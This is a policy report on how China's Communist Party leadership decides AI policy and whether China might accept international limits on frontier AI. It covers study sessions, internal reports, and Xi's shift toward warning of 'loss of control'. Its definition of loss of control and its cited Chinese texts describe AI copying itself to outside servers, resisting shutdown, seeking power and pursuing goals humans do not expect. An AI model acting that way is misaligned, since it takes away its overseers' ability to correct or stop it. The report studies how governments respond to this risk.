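# How China's leaders decide on frontier AI risk, and whether China would join international limits on AI

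## The question, the actors and the evidence

China is the only country besides the United States whose companies build AI models close to the most capable in the world. Its government already regulates AI closely, focusing mostly on the content that recommendation feeds and chatbots show the public. Whether to join other governments in limiting the most advanced systems is a separate decision for a few leaders of the Chinese Communist Party, who deliberate in private and publish only their conclusions.

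*Frontier AI* means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the models that qualify change quickly. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), a test report from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, puts a Chinese model from June 2026 about level with GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released in December 2025 and had since surpassed with its own newer models. Negotiators who wanted to limit "frontier" models would therefore need a measure to define them, such as the computing power used in training or a score on tests of dangerous skills.

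*Loss of control* means that AI systems act against human intentions in ways people cannot stop, for example by copying themselves to outside servers and resisting every attempt to shut them down. A criminal's use of a chatbot to write malware is usually called misuse instead, because a person is still in charge. The Chinese term, 失控 (*shīkòng*), is broader and also covers social or political disorder, such as a protest or rumour that the authorities can no longer contain. An official who warns of 失控 in connection with AI may mean either danger, and an English translation usually hides this ambiguity.

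*Restraint* covers any agreed limit on building or using AI, from a ban on one use to a halt in development.

### Why the United States and China count for so much

Epoch AI, a research group, combined many tests into a single index and found that every model at the frontier from 2023 to the end of 2025 came from the United States. Chinese models trailed by four to 14 months, with an average of seven. A 2025 model from the French company Mistral scored below the leading Chinese and American models of that spring on the same index. A treaty that left out the United States and China would thus bind no developer at the frontier, while a limit that only Americans observed would give Chinese companies time to catch up. ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026) reports that President Donald Trump uses the second point to argue against any regulation. Dario Amodei,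 the head of the American company Anthropic, drew the opposite conclusion in September 2026, when he called for a slowdown and wrote that "global pacing will require cooperation with China". He also urged Washington to keep the most advanced chips out of Chinese hands.

At the end of 2026 the best Chinese models are roughly half a year behind the best American ones, and the gap looks larger on some of the harder tests. *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), a comparison of hacking skills by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), found that a model the Chinese company Moonshot released in October did about as well as one Anthropic released in June. Huxiu's *中国模型全部跌出前10，中美的AI差距又拉大了？* (2026), a column on a Chinese business site, describes a widening gap. On 8 December no Chinese model was in the top ten of the testing firm Artificial Analysis's index, and the best Chinese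 model, MiniMax-M4, scored 18 points below Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. In January the gap had been 4 points. The column attributes the change to a burst of American releases and to a revision of the index that gave more weight to unpublished questions and long multi-step tasks.

Public tests tend to understate how far Chinese models trail American ones, which helps to explain why other estimates of the gap are so much smaller. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) describes the gap as almost completely closed. But in CAISI's evaluation, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 scored 75 per cent on a well-known public set of programming problems, against 81 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and 42 against 78 on a programming test that CAISI keeps private. Unlike the private problems, the public ones could have been in the models' training data.

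We also can't tell from a lag in months how the lag would change under an agreement. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) divide Chinese capability into a homegrown part and a part derived from the United States, for example through smuggled chips or distillation (training a model on the outputs of a stronger one). If American companies slowed down, the US-derived part would presumably slow too, but it is uncertain how far the homegrown part could carry China alone. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* points out that in a single year Anthropic spent over ten times more on computing power than the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu (now Z.ai) combined. On the other hand, the delivery company Meituan trained a strong model in 2026 entirely on Chinese chips.

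Meituan is one of many Chinese companies developing AI. In *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, Gul (2026) counts three American companies at the frontier (Anthropic, OpenAI and Google) and dozens of competitive developers in China. The Chinese developers include the internet giants Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent, as well as DeepSeek, which began as a hedge fund's side project, and Z.ai, which came out of Tsinghua University. Promises from the three American companies would cover most of the American frontier, but no small group of Chinese companies could make promises on behalf of the others, so a Chinese promise would need the state's backing. Many Chinese developers also release open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and alter. AISI notes that users can remove the safeguards from such a model and that nobody can recall it. A limit on these models would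 therefore have to take effect before release.

### Five levels of restraint

Proposals for restraint differ so much in what they require that a plain yes or no from Beijing would mean little. They fall into five levels, ordered from least to most by how much a government gives up.

1. **Talks and incident notification.** Governments discuss the dangers and agree to warn each other when an AI system causes, or nearly causes, harm across a border. Nobody surrenders a capability.
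2. **Shared testing and information.** Public institutes or companies exchange test methods and results, and perhaps examine the same model. The price is exposure: a full result on hacking skills is also a description of a weapon.
3. **Bans on particular uses or capabilities.** Examples would be a rule that keeps AI out of the decision to launch nuclear weapons, or one against releasing models that can help a novice make a pathogen.
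4. **Limits on the pace or scale of development.** States might cap the computing power that goes into one model, or agree on a minimum interval between generations. Amodei's proposal belongs here.
5. **A halt.** Developers stop training more capable models, for a fixed time or until they meet some condition. An open letter that the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, organised in 2023 asked for six months.

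A government need not accept these levels in order. It can declare a level 3 ban on its own, in one sentence, and still refuse level 2 because it does not want foreigners near its models. A level 3 promise may also be easier to make than a level 4 promise but harder to check. A data centre large enough to train a frontier model draws a great deal of power and is hard to hide, whereas foreign inspectors are unlikely to see the software inside a nuclear command post.

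### The Party and the state

Two hierarchies govern China, the Communist Party and the state, and the Party commands the state. The state has a cabinet, ministries, a legislature and courts. The Party has its own bodies at every level, chooses the people who fill the important state posts, and sets the policy they carry out.

Xi Jinping heads the Party as General Secretary. He is also state president and chairs the commission that commands the armed forces. The Politburo, the Party's leading body, has about two dozen members, and its smaller Standing Committee holds most of the power. Central commissions are Party bodies, each chaired by a top leader, that coordinate the ministries on one policy area, such as cyberspace or national security. *Political authorisation* is approval of a position by these leaders that lets officials, experts and companies act on it or speak openly about it.

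The State Council, the cabinet under the premier, runs the ministries. The lead ministry on AI has changed with the leadership's worries. *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) describes a first period, from 2017 to early 2020, in which the Ministry of Science and Technology promoted the industry and hardly anyone regulated it. From 2020 the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the main regulator of online services, took over and wrote rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022 and Chinese leaders saw that their country was behind, the National Development and Reform Commission, the state's economic planning agency, gained influence alongside the CAC.

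Singer and Sheehan see a cycle in this, in which leaders loosen control to promote growth when they feel technologically weak and tighten it when they feel strong. By that logic, the rankings of December 2026 would give leaders a reason to loosen control. But in 2020 leaders tightened control over information and rich technology companies, so the cycle is a weaker guide to how they would treat a model that its own developers could not stop.

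The People's Liberation Army belongs to the Party and answers to the Central Military Commission, which Xi chairs, rather than to the State Council. So a civilian ministry that signed an AI agreement could not bind the military on its own authority.

Much of the technical knowledge lies below the top leadership. State-backed laboratories, chiefly the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, do research and connect officials with scientists, while companies build most of the leading models. Researchers can judge whether a model is dangerous, but the power to restrain it belongs to leaders who cannot make that judgment. This *expertise-authority gap* exists in other countries too, but it is sharper in China because people lower down need permission to speak plainly to their superiors, at least in public.

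### How outsiders learn what the leaders think

The Party publishes summaries of Politburo meetings, but not minutes, through the state news agency Xinhua. It also publishes summaries of the study sessions at which an expert lectures to the Politburo. These summaries are good evidence of what the leadership wants the rest of the system to do, but poor evidence of how the leaders reached a decision, because they leave out who objected and which options were dropped. Specialists read them for standard formulations (提法), the phrases that officials repeat word for word. When the leadership adopts a new phrase or alters an old one, policy has usually changed. Omissions are harder to interpret, because leaders may discuss a danger at length in private and leave it out of the summary.

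Speeches give more of the reasoning. The Party often waits months to publish a speech by Xi, then prints an edited version or extracts in *Qiushi*, its main theoretical journal. The publication date can matter as much as the delivery date because it shows when the leadership wanted officials to study the text. Articles by other people in Party journals need more caution. A serving minister is probably explaining an agreed position, while a professor may be arguing for one the Party has not adopted.

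Draft rules and technical standards are the best-documented evidence. In April 2023 the CAC issued a draft regulation on generative AI that would have required developers to ensure the truth and accuracy of all their training data and outputs, which no developer could do. Scholars and companies objected, and the final text of July 2023 was softer. Outsiders can compare the two versions to see which requirements were weakened. Standards, such as those of the national cybersecurity standards committee known as TC260, also show which dangers official documents now recognize. They do not show that anyone on the Politburo has read them, and many are voluntary.

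Outsiders know about the restricted reports that experts send up to China's leaders, and the written instructions that leaders send back down, mostly from interviews and from the occasional institute that boasts its report was read. Most people who are willing to talk to foreign researchers already deal with foreigners, and they rarely agree to be named.

Chinese scientists' public statements are plentiful but easy to misread. According to the essay *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*, experienced speakers avoid contradicting a settled Party line, and some repeat a message on instruction whether or not they believe it. When the leadership has not made up its mind, experts have considerable room to give their own views, and the topics they choose are some evidence of what they think. So it matters whether a line existed when the speaker made a remark. A bold warning made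 before there is a line is evidence of the scientist's views but tells us little about the Politburo's, while the same warning made afterwards may reflect only the line. Sudden agreement among people who used to differ suggests that a line has been set.

The essay also gives a reason to doubt that such warnings are staged to deceive foreigners. Most of those it collects come from talks given in Chinese to Chinese audiences, with no English version. Vanity is more likely to distort them, as some scientists may want to be counted among the world's far-sighted technologists. According to the essay, this is most likely when a scientist's interest is recent and shallow.

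One week in September 2026 shows how these rules apply. After Amodei's essay appeared, ABC News reported, China's foreign ministry complained of "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition", and *Global Times*, a state-run newspaper, called the essay a "Cold War playbook". The next day Cui Tiankai, a former ambassador to Washington, told a defence conference in Beijing that the two countries should build up their dialogue on AI. Only the ministry spoke for the government. The newspaper is usually harsher than the diplomats, and a retired ambassador can suggest ideas that a serving one cannot. Still, all three statements would fit a leadership that welcomes talks (level 1) and rejects any plan tied to chip controls. They provide no evidence either way on levels 3 to 5.

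Chinese claims about the technology need the same care. On 9 October 2026, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), an article in the state's English-language newspaper China Daily, put the gap between the two countries' best models at around 3 per cent, the lowest on record. Two months later, Huxiu told Chinese readers that their country's models had dropped out of the top ten. The two reports used different measures, and new American models had come out in between, but a foreigner who read only China Daily would have missed how openly people in China discuss being behind.

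## How the top leadership authorises a policy

A Chinese policy on AI usually becomes official in stages. Someone brings an issue to a leader, the leader comments on it in writing, a central commission or a ministry drafts a response, and a high-level meeting settles the wording. Ministries, provinces and companies then compete to show that they are carrying out the policy. Leaders can skip a stage or send a draft back, and outsiders see little of the process until the wording is published.

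### How an issue reaches a leader

Some issues reach the top leadership through sudden events, such as the release of ChatGPT in late 2022 or of DeepSeek's R1 model, which seems to have surprised China's own leaders in early 2025. Others are raised from below in internal reports (内参). According to Yang and Jia (2023), in *Formation and functioning of internal reference in six cases*, officials, senior journalists and academics write these reports for the highest leaders alone. They send them through advisory bodies and other direct channels rather than up through the bureaucracy.

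A leader who takes an interest in a document may write a comment (批示) on it. China Media Project's *Written Comments* explains that this comment can express the leader's attitude, approve a course of action and name the office that should handle it. The matter then takes priority. Hu Qiaomu, a veteran Party leader, told an American audience in 1989 that leaders comment on three kinds of document: papers from Party and government departments, research from think tanks and universities, and letters from the public. Some universities count a comment from a leader at provincial level or above as equal to an article in a leading journal, which gives scholars a reason to write what a leader is likely to welcome.

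The leader's rank matters too. Comments by Xi and by the premier once had overlapping names, but China Media Project finds that under Xi they have become distinct acts. After an earthquake in Sichuan, for example, the *People's Daily* reported that Xi had issued "important instructions" while Premier Li Keqiang had given "written comments".

An idea can fail at this stage without anyone rejecting it, because officials have no instruction to act on a report unless a leader comments on it. Few of these comments become public, so if nothing follows a report on the dangers of AI, outsiders usually can't tell whether the leaders never saw it or saw it and did nothing.

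Officials may still argue about a policy while they wait for the top leadership to decide. Howard Wang (2025), in *Political Discourse, Debate, and Decisionmaking in the Chinese Communist Party*, a study for the American research organisation RAND, writes that Party members can dispute a proposal in internal channels, but in open ones they present what leaders have already settled. In a restricted paper, a ministry researcher could recommend a cap on training runs. If a serving diplomat suggested the same cap to an American counterpart, it would look like an offer from the Chinese government.

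### Who drafts, and who can hold up a draft

Howard Wang's account of how the Party produces a major document relies on Wu Guoguang, a scholar who took part in the process in the 1980s. Leaders pick a drafting team and give it directions. The team researches and writes a text, other leaders and interested bodies send in revisions, and a political body, typically the Politburo, approves the result. The report to a Party Congress, which meets every five years, goes through several thousand revisions over about a year. In The East is Read's *Zhao Shukai*, a man who spent four decades around rural policy documents says that drafters have to "dance in shackles".

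Ministries can block a policy while it is being revised. Political scientists call the Chinese system *fragmented authoritarianism*, a model that Kenneth Lieberthal and others developed in the late 1980s and early 1990s. Power is concentrated at the top, but below it many ministries and provinces hold equal rank and can't give each other orders. They have to bargain, and a ministry that dislikes a proposal can delay it until someone senior intervenes. Andrew Mertha later extended the model to include journalists, activists and other outsiders in the bargaining.

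The 2023 rules on generative AI, which the CAC softened after scholars and companies objected, also show how ministries compete. Seven agencies signed the final text, with the CAC first and the National Development and Reform Commission, the economic planning agency, second. Singer and Sheehan explain that the order of signatures is one measure of an agency's influence, and that budgets and careers depend on it. The planning agency was also promoting a procedure for checking how new regulations would affect the economy. A rule that slowed AI companies would have to pass that check.

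Disagreement between ministries often affects how a policy is worded. Xu Zhong, then head of research at China's central bank, argued in 2019 that many broad and vague policy documents simply reflect indecision among departments (reported in Zichen Wang, 2025, *Broad, Vague Policy Language is Just Indecision (2019)*). But vagueness can also be deliberate. *Ambiguity and Clarity in China's Adaptive Policy Communication* analyses nearly 5,000 central directives from 1978 to 2017 and sorts them into those that clearly endorse a policy, those that forbid something, and those that leave unclear what is allowed. The unclear ones usually encourage local officials to experiment.

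Provinces can try out subsidies or pilot schemes before Beijing decides on a policy, and scholars can publish draft laws. A group at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences has written three versions of a model AI law. The third, from March 2025, would require licences for high-risk uses and protect whistleblowers. It has no official standing, as the newsletter AI Safety in China points out, and the government has delayed its own plans for a comprehensive law. Provinces cannot pilot a treaty, however, so an international limit would lack the local trial that often precedes a national policy.

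### Which central commissions hold AI

When ministries can't agree, a central commission can settle the matter because its chair outranks the ministers. At least four of these commissions have a claim to authority over some part of AI.

| Central commission | Last chair known from public reports | Its claim on AI |
|---|---|---|
| Science and Technology | Ding Xuexiang, executive vice-premier | Research and technological self-reliance |
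| Cyberspace Affairs | Cai Qi, Xi's chief of staff | Online services and content; the CAC is its office |
| Military-Civil Fusion Development | Xi Jinping | Technology with civilian and military uses |
| National Security | Xi Jinping | Dangers to the state, broadly defined |

Any limit on military AI would also need the Central Military Commission's approval.

Even the names of the chairs can take a long time to become public. The Party set up the science and technology commission in March 2023 but did not reveal its head until June 2024, when state media used Ding's title in a report on a conference, according to William Zheng in *China reveals Ding Xuexiang as head of Communist Party science and technology*. For more than a year, a foreign government could not have known for certain who ran the Party's main technology body. Cai's appointment to replace Xi, also in 2023, became public only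 in 2024.

It is also unclear which commission would lead on a limit for frontier models. Ding is the most visible candidate. He still headed the science and technology commission in January 2025, according to Xinhua's *Senior Chinese official urges promotion of sci-tech advancements* (2025). Xinhua's *Chinese vice premier discusses AI with Tsinghua SEM advisory board members* (2026) reports that in October 2026 he discussed AI development and governance with a group of foreign executives and scholars that included Tim Cook. The report identifies him as a vice-premier and a member of the Standing Committee, so we can't tell whether he was speaking for the commission. A dispute between Ding and Cai would presumably end up at the Standing Committee, which rarely discloses its agenda.

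The military-civil fusion commission shares members with other leadership bodies, which may help with coordination. According to Asia Society's *Decoding Chinese Politics*, Xi's deputies on the commission include the premier and the executive vice-premier. The executive vice-premier, who has the widest civilian responsibility for AI, also runs the commission's office and so has a role in military AI as well.

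### How a phrase becomes policy

Once leaders agree, they usually fix the decision in a standard formulation, and changing a single adjective can mark a change in policy. Until 2013, the Party gave markets a "fundamental role" in allocating resources. A major reform document that year, which took some 200 days to draft and went to Xi several times, changed this to a "decisive role". Howard Wang notes that official accounts credit Xi personally with the new adjective, but warns that these accounts may flatter him.

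Officials show their support by repeating a new phrase in speeches and articles, a practice known as *biaotai* (表态). Open opposition is very rare, but officials can resist by leaving the phrase out. In Wang's main example, Xi began to argue in 2014 that the Party should give security the same weight as economic growth, which had been its declared first priority since 2002. He tried several versions of a phrase for this idea, but hardly anyone repeated them. The Party still put growth first in its main collective documents of 2015 and 2016. The leadership did not adopt an "integrated approach to development and security" until 2020. Chinese newspapers used the phrase 40 times in 2019, 655 times in 2020 and 1,594 times in 2021.

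Wang infers that other leaders resisted Xi for six years. He admits that the method works only in hindsight, because nobody in 2014 could tell whether a phrase was being blocked or was just slow to be adopted. Xi may also have been content to experiment. He did not need the slogan to act, since he had already created the National Security Commission. Still, the case suggests that not every phrase Xi uses immediately becomes Party doctrine.

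The most authoritative wording on AI safety came from the Third Plenum of July 2024, a full meeting of the Party's Central Committee, which has several hundred members. The plenum set economic and social policy for years ahead, and its decision included an instruction to "establish an AI safety supervision and regulation system". Two Party publishers then released a book of questions and answers to help officials carry out the decision, according to CSIS, an American think tank.

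The sentence on AI safety permitted action but did not name a ministry or set a deadline. Singer and Sheehan found that months passed without a clear sign of a government-connected safety institution. CnAISDA, a network of existing expert institutions that describes itself as China's counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes, appeared in February 2025. If the vague wording had been meant to invite experiments, one might have expected rival agencies or cities to quickly set up their own institutes. The delay looks more like the indecision that Xu Zhong described, although ministries may have been preparing something in private.

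### What happens at a study session

Politburo study sessions are a less formal way to set a policy line than plenums, and they happen more often. Takshashila Institution's *High Politics in China* (2026) distinguishes them from the Politburo's ordinary meetings, which are usually monthly and deal with policy proposals and progress on earlier decisions. According to CSIS, the current Politburo held 27 study sessions between taking office in October 2022 and 30 July 2026, the latest on defence. That is about seven a year, so a session on AI takes one of only a few available slots.

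Politburo members can propose topics from their own areas of responsibility, and the Party's General Office, the commissions and policy institutes can submit others. Hart (2021), in *The CCP's Shifting Priorities*, thinks Xi probably has the final say over which topics are chosen, which would give him a veto. Xi also influences the bodies that submit topics. No outsider has seen how topics are chosen, so his veto is an inference from his position.

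According to *The Chinese Communist Party Politburo Collective Study Sessions* (Gore, 2020), the Party's Central Policy Research Office then looks for a lecturer and presumably vets the lecture. Qin Yaqing, who lectured on world politics in 2004, spent four months and several mock seminars preparing a 45-minute talk. Lecturers go through up to three dress rehearsals, according to an anonymous essay in the newsletter ChinaTalk.

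The session lasts about two hours. According to Gore, the standard timetable is 80 minutes of lecture, 30 of questions and discussion, and 10 for the General Secretary to conclude. Xi has often taken much longer. Gore estimates from the length of the published text that Xi's speech at his first session in 2012 would have taken 45 to 50 minutes to read aloud. Afterwards Xinhua reports the topic, the lecturer, some of those present and selected remarks by the General Secretary, but not the discussion. The full text of Xi's 2015 speech on Marxist economics came out almost five years later.

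Analysts disagree about how much leaders learn from these sessions. Takshashila Institution describes them as a way to obtain expert input and refine the Party's thinking. Gore sees the sessions under Xi as closer to policy signalling or even a "political charade". All 88 lecturers in the first term of Xi's predecessor, Hu Jintao, were scholars, whereas Xi's first term included 35 from outside academia, mostly officials describing their own work. An education specialist who lectured in 2006 believed that the discussion after his talk helped bring about new subsidies for poor rural students. But that was under Hu, and lecturers have an obvious reason to believe they had influence. After months of vetting, a speaker today is unlikely to tell Xi anything his staff did not expect.

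### The AI sessions of 2018 and 2025

The Politburo held its first study session on AI on 31 October 2018, where Gao Wen of Peking University lectured. Zheng Nanning of Xi'an Jiaotong University lectured at the second, on 25 April 2025. ChinaTalk suggests that the 2018 session explained how officials should carry out the 2017 national AI plan, and that DeepSeek's success prompted the 2025 session. Three months of preparation starting in January 2025 would fit the April date. The essay also notes that each session came about two and a half years after a foreign breakthrough. The first followed the 2016 victory of Google DeepMind's AlphaGo over the Go champion Lee Sedol, and the second followed ChatGPT. These two cases suggest, but are too few to establish, that the Politburo may take up a new danger well after specialists have noticed it.

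Zheng was an unexpected choice to anyone who thought the subject was frontier AI. He made his name in computer vision and pattern recognition, and Geopolitechs' *China Sets Ambitious Agenda for AI in High-Level CPC Politburo Study* credits him with founding a well-known competition for self-driving cars. AI Safety in China notes that he had rarely discussed large language models in public. In DigiChina's *Forum*, a collection of specialists' reactions, Helen Toner of Georgetown University took his selection as a sign that the Politburo was not especially interested in recent developments such as generative AI. ChinaTalk was more hopeful, noting that both lecturers had spoken about risk. Gao co-wrote a 2021 paper on the dangers of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most mental tasks, and Zheng has warned that technology can cause disasters. Zheng's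 lecture is unpublished, and his career is consistent with either reading.

The official summary, translated by the Georgetown research centre CSET as *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025), is firmer evidence. In it, Xi first describes AI as a strategic technology, then calls for Chinese chips and software, more applications in industry, government support and better training of talent. He turns to risk only after that, and ends with international cooperation.

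Much of this had already appeared in 2018. Xi had called AI a strategic technology and the earlier summary had included the demand that AI be "safe, reliable and controllable". It had also described weak basic research as a problem, and China's data and large market as strengths. The 2025 summary moved applications into the headline and added a passage on helping developing countries. It also added a full paragraph on safety, in which Xi spoke of "unprecedented risks and challenges" and asked for systems of technology monitoring, early warning and emergency response. In DigiChina's collection, Gabriel Wagner and Jason Zhou of Concordia AI, a Beijing-based AI safety organisation, observe that documents at this level normally contain a sentence or two on safety.

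The same summary did not mention language models, AGI or any particular danger. Its most concrete safety measures were not new. Wagner and Zhou trace similar ones to AI ethics guidelines from 2021 and a February 2025 revision of the national emergency plan. Officials had written about monitoring and emergency response well before Xi backed the idea.

Later texts repeat some of Xi's wording. In August 2025 the State Council issued instructions for "AI+", its programme to spread AI through the economy. They listed China's advantages as abundant data, a complete industrial system and many places to apply the technology, almost the same list Xi had given in April. In CSET's translation, the general requirements also include "security and controllability". Xi's language from the older session was still in use in July 2026. On the eve of a speech by Xi in Shanghai, China Daily's *China steps up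 AI growth, governance* (2026) opened with his 2018 image of AI as the "lead goose", the bird at the front that shelters the others from the wind.

### What happens once the wording is fixed

Once the top leadership approves a policy, lower levels of government compete to apply it. In 2017 provinces and cities responded to the national AI plan with their own strategies, research parks and subsidies. Singer and Sheehan describe the AI+ initiative, in its early form, as a rallying cry that left localities to work out the details. The northeastern province of Liaoning promised an AI industry worth 100 billion yuan by 2027, centred on its two largest cities. Ministries also quote the leader's words to justify their own plans. Hart notes that when the industry ministry and the CAC issued guidance on blockchain in June 2021, they cited a speech Xi had made at a study session in October 2019.

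Officials can still frustrate a policy at this point by praising it and doing little. Howard Wang reports that a local official complained that a report is good only if it mentions the tasks superiors have handed down. Party newspapers have repeatedly attacked people who declare support and then fail to act.

This way of carrying out policy probably suits growth better than restraint. A governor can count new companies and data centres and take credit for them, but would find it much harder to take credit for preventing a dangerous model, particularly if a neighbouring province attracted the developer instead. A limit on frontier AI would need a ministry with the power to inspect and punish, because the usual competition among local officials to please Beijing would not be enough.

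### How much waits for Xi?

One view of Chinese politics is that nothing important happens until Xi decides. He heads the most important bodies, edits major documents and closes the study sessions with a speech that officials across the country then study. Hart wrote in 2021 that Xi had more personal control over the central commissions than any recent predecessor.

That view fits poorly with the regulations China has passed. There is no public sign that Xi took part when the CAC softened its 2023 rules on generative AI. He has also handed the cyberspace commission to Cai and put Ding in charge of the one for science and technology. Neil Thomas of the Asia Society told the *South China Morning Post* that Ding's appointment suggested Xi felt more secure than in his first two terms. But a secure leader can delegate and keep the power to overrule, so the delegation is evidence about Xi's workload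 more than about the limits of his authority.

The opposite view is that experts and ministries shape most policy before it reaches Xi. The monitoring and early-warning measures fit this view well. Xi's description of AI in April 2025 as an "international public good" is weaker evidence, because even if the phrase came from scientists, he did not use it to make their argument. Scott Singer, writing for DigiChina, traced the phrase to a 2024 statement from a meeting of Chinese and Western scientists in Venice. ChinaTalk points to Xue Lan, a Tsinghua professor who helped write the statement and has lectured to the Politburo three times. But the statement called AI *safety* a public good, because everyone gains when one country prevents a disaster. Xi applied the phrase to AI itself, in a passage about sharing the technology with poorer countries.

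The two views apply to different decisions. Once the leadership has accepted a goal, such as controlling what chatbots tell the public, experts and ministries can do a great deal. They write the tests, argue over the thresholds and talk each other out of impossible demands. But changing the goal or binding China to a promise abroad requires the top leadership. The scholars who wrote the model AI law have revised it repeatedly but have not been able to make it government policy. A limit on frontier development would both set a new goal and bind China abroad, so the people who wait for Xi on this subject are mostly right to do so.

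### What centralisation means for restraint

Until the leadership approves a position, Chinese negotiators can do little more than listen, ask questions and repeat existing official wording. They can't easily suggest that Beijing might accept a cap if Washington relaxed its chip controls, because even a tentative offer needs authorisation. Retired officials and academics can speak more freely, but their statements don't commit China. A foreign government that demands a concrete Chinese proposal before starting talks may therefore be asking for something the negotiators have no power to give.

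Once the top leadership approves a commitment, China could announce it quickly, because Xi does not have to win a vote in an independent legislature. Officials who had kept quiet would repeat the new line within days. This speed applies best to a declaration, such as a level 3 ban on one use of AI. Carrying out a commitment takes longer. The blockchain guidance came 20 months after Xi's speech, and CnAISDA, which is not a regulator, was launched seven months after the Third Plenum. For shared testing (level 2) or a cap on computing power (level 4), the CAC, the planning agency, the security services and perhaps the army would have to agree on who lets inspectors in and who pays.

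Once the leadership settles on a policy line, it is also hard to change. The Party treats its formulations as scientifically correct, so officials aren't allowed to soften them in a negotiation. If the leadership adopted a phrase that rejected limits on AI development, Chinese diplomats would have to repeat it until the same few leaders replaced it. Foreign governments and Chinese scientists who want restraint have their best chance of influencing the wording before the leadership adopts it, while officials can still disagree in their internal reports.

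## What the leadership has said about losing control of AI

Xi Jinping's first known mention of "loss of control" (失控) specifically over AI was in a speech in July 2026. Until then he had asked for AI to be "controllable", a word that can also refer to censorship or to the use of Chinese-made chips. Four months after his speech, the Party's main theoretical journal printed a warning that AI might threaten human survival. Over the same period, the leadership pressed companies and local governments to adopt AI faster. Analysts disagree about what kind of control the leadership wants.

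### From "controllable" to "loss of control"

The phrase "safe, reliable and controllable" goes back at least to the Politburo's 2018 study session on AI. It describes a desirable product but doesn't name a danger or specify who should control the technology. In DigiChina's collection of reactions to Xi's July 2026 Shanghai speech, Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, a German think tank, points out that "control" in Chinese AI policy may mean political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. Censors, cyber-defence officials and chip companies could therefore all support the phrase for different reasons.

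Chinese diplomats were more specific when they spoke abroad. In July 2023 Zhang Jun, then ambassador to the United Nations, told the Security Council that AI must not become a "runaway wild horse" and that people must be able to "press the stop button at critical moments". These quotations come from *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that campaigns for a halt to developing superhuman AI. Because the memo collects statements that favour cooperation, many of them from speeches to foreigners, it is useful for the exact wording but a poor guide to the leadership's priorities.

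Ding Xuexiang, who headed the Party's science and technology commission, warned at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2025 that the world would see a "gray rhino", meaning a large and obvious danger that people ignore, if "reckless competition among countries" continued. He wanted governments to write rules under the United Nations. Ding outranked Zhang but was less precise. He blamed rivalry between states without specifying the danger, so he could have meant a military accident or an AI that nobody could switch off.

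Xi requested monitoring and early-warning systems at the April 2025 study session, but the published summary did not identify the danger they were meant to address. He came closer to identifying it in January 2026. According to The Star's *Move fast, but obey the rules* (2026), a reprinted New York Times report, he told a study session that China was on the verge of an "epoch-making" technological revolution and must not let new technology "spiral out of control". He compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet. The newspaper presents the warning as one about AI, but Arcesati writes that Xi was discussing future technologies in general. If she is right, Xi had not yet applied the language of lost control to AI in particular.

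On 8 July 2026 Xi told a national gathering of scientists that AI and other frontier technologies were spreading faster and that their "double-edged sword" effect was "increasingly evident". Trivium China's *Xi Jinping grows wary of AI risks* (2026), a note from a consultancy that follows Chinese policy, describes this as a move from "might go wrong" to "is going wrong". The speech was otherwise upbeat, and "double-edged sword" is general enough that Xi could have been thinking of fraud or lost jobs rather than loss of control.

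Xi was more direct nine days later in Shanghai, when he opened the World AI Conference (WAIC) in person for the first time. In MIRI's English version, he said that governments must "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control". He again asked for monitoring, early warning and emergency response, but he added laws and regulations and said the purpose was to prevent abuse and ensure that AI is "always under human control". Arcesati calls the speech Xi's first known mention of loss of control as a risk specific to AI. The speech was public, so outsiders could read his full argument instead of relying on a summary.

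Xiaomeng Lu of Eurasia Group, a consultancy, notes in DigiChina's collection that Chinese leaders used to leave safety to the end of their remarks or mention it briefly in a list. In Shanghai, Xi made safety the second of his four main points, after open cooperation and innovation, and before respect for different civilisations and global governance.

Chinese regulators described the danger before Xi did, and in more detail. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), a Reuters report, traces the scenario to a safety framework of September 2024, which did not rule out that future AI might copy itself, seek power and compete with humans for control. Xi's Shanghai speech came 22 months later. As in April 2025, he was giving political backing to an idea officials had already written down.

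### The security minister's essay

Chen Yixin heads the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence agency. On 13 September 2026, two months after the Shanghai speech, he published an essay on AI that had little in common with it. According to Catherine Thorbecke's Straits Times column *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026), Chen's main concern was that deepfakes, influence operations and large-scale "cognitive warfare" could destroy social stability. Cyberthreats, including the theft of personal data, came second. He did not mention human extinction, although American researchers had been warning about it all week.

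Reuters highlighted another passage, in which Chen wrote that advanced American models such as Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber could seriously endanger China's critical information infrastructure. *China's spy chief reveals growing fears over AI's impact on communist party rule* (2026), a report in the Pakistani newspaper The News International, describes the whole essay as a warning about the Party's hold on power. In all these accounts, the danger is misuse by people who turn AI against China or the Party, not a system that its own makers can't stop.

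Chen's essay deserves more weight than a professor's because he is a serving minister. But his job includes worrying about foreign spies and unrest, so his list shows what his ministry would contribute to a debate on AI risk rather than how the Standing Committee would rank the dangers. A minister for science might have ranked them in the opposite order.

### The *Qiushi* article on an "intelligence explosion"

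The strongest wording so far appeared on 16 November 2026 in *Qiushi*. *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to respond to the real challenges of global AI governance"; 青原, 2026) says that frontier models already show signs of breaking away from human constraints. It adds that during an "intelligence explosion" (智能爆发), AI could develop goals that differ from what humans expect, which might even put human survival at risk. English-speaking researchers use "intelligence explosion" for a process in which AI systems improve their own design faster and faster.

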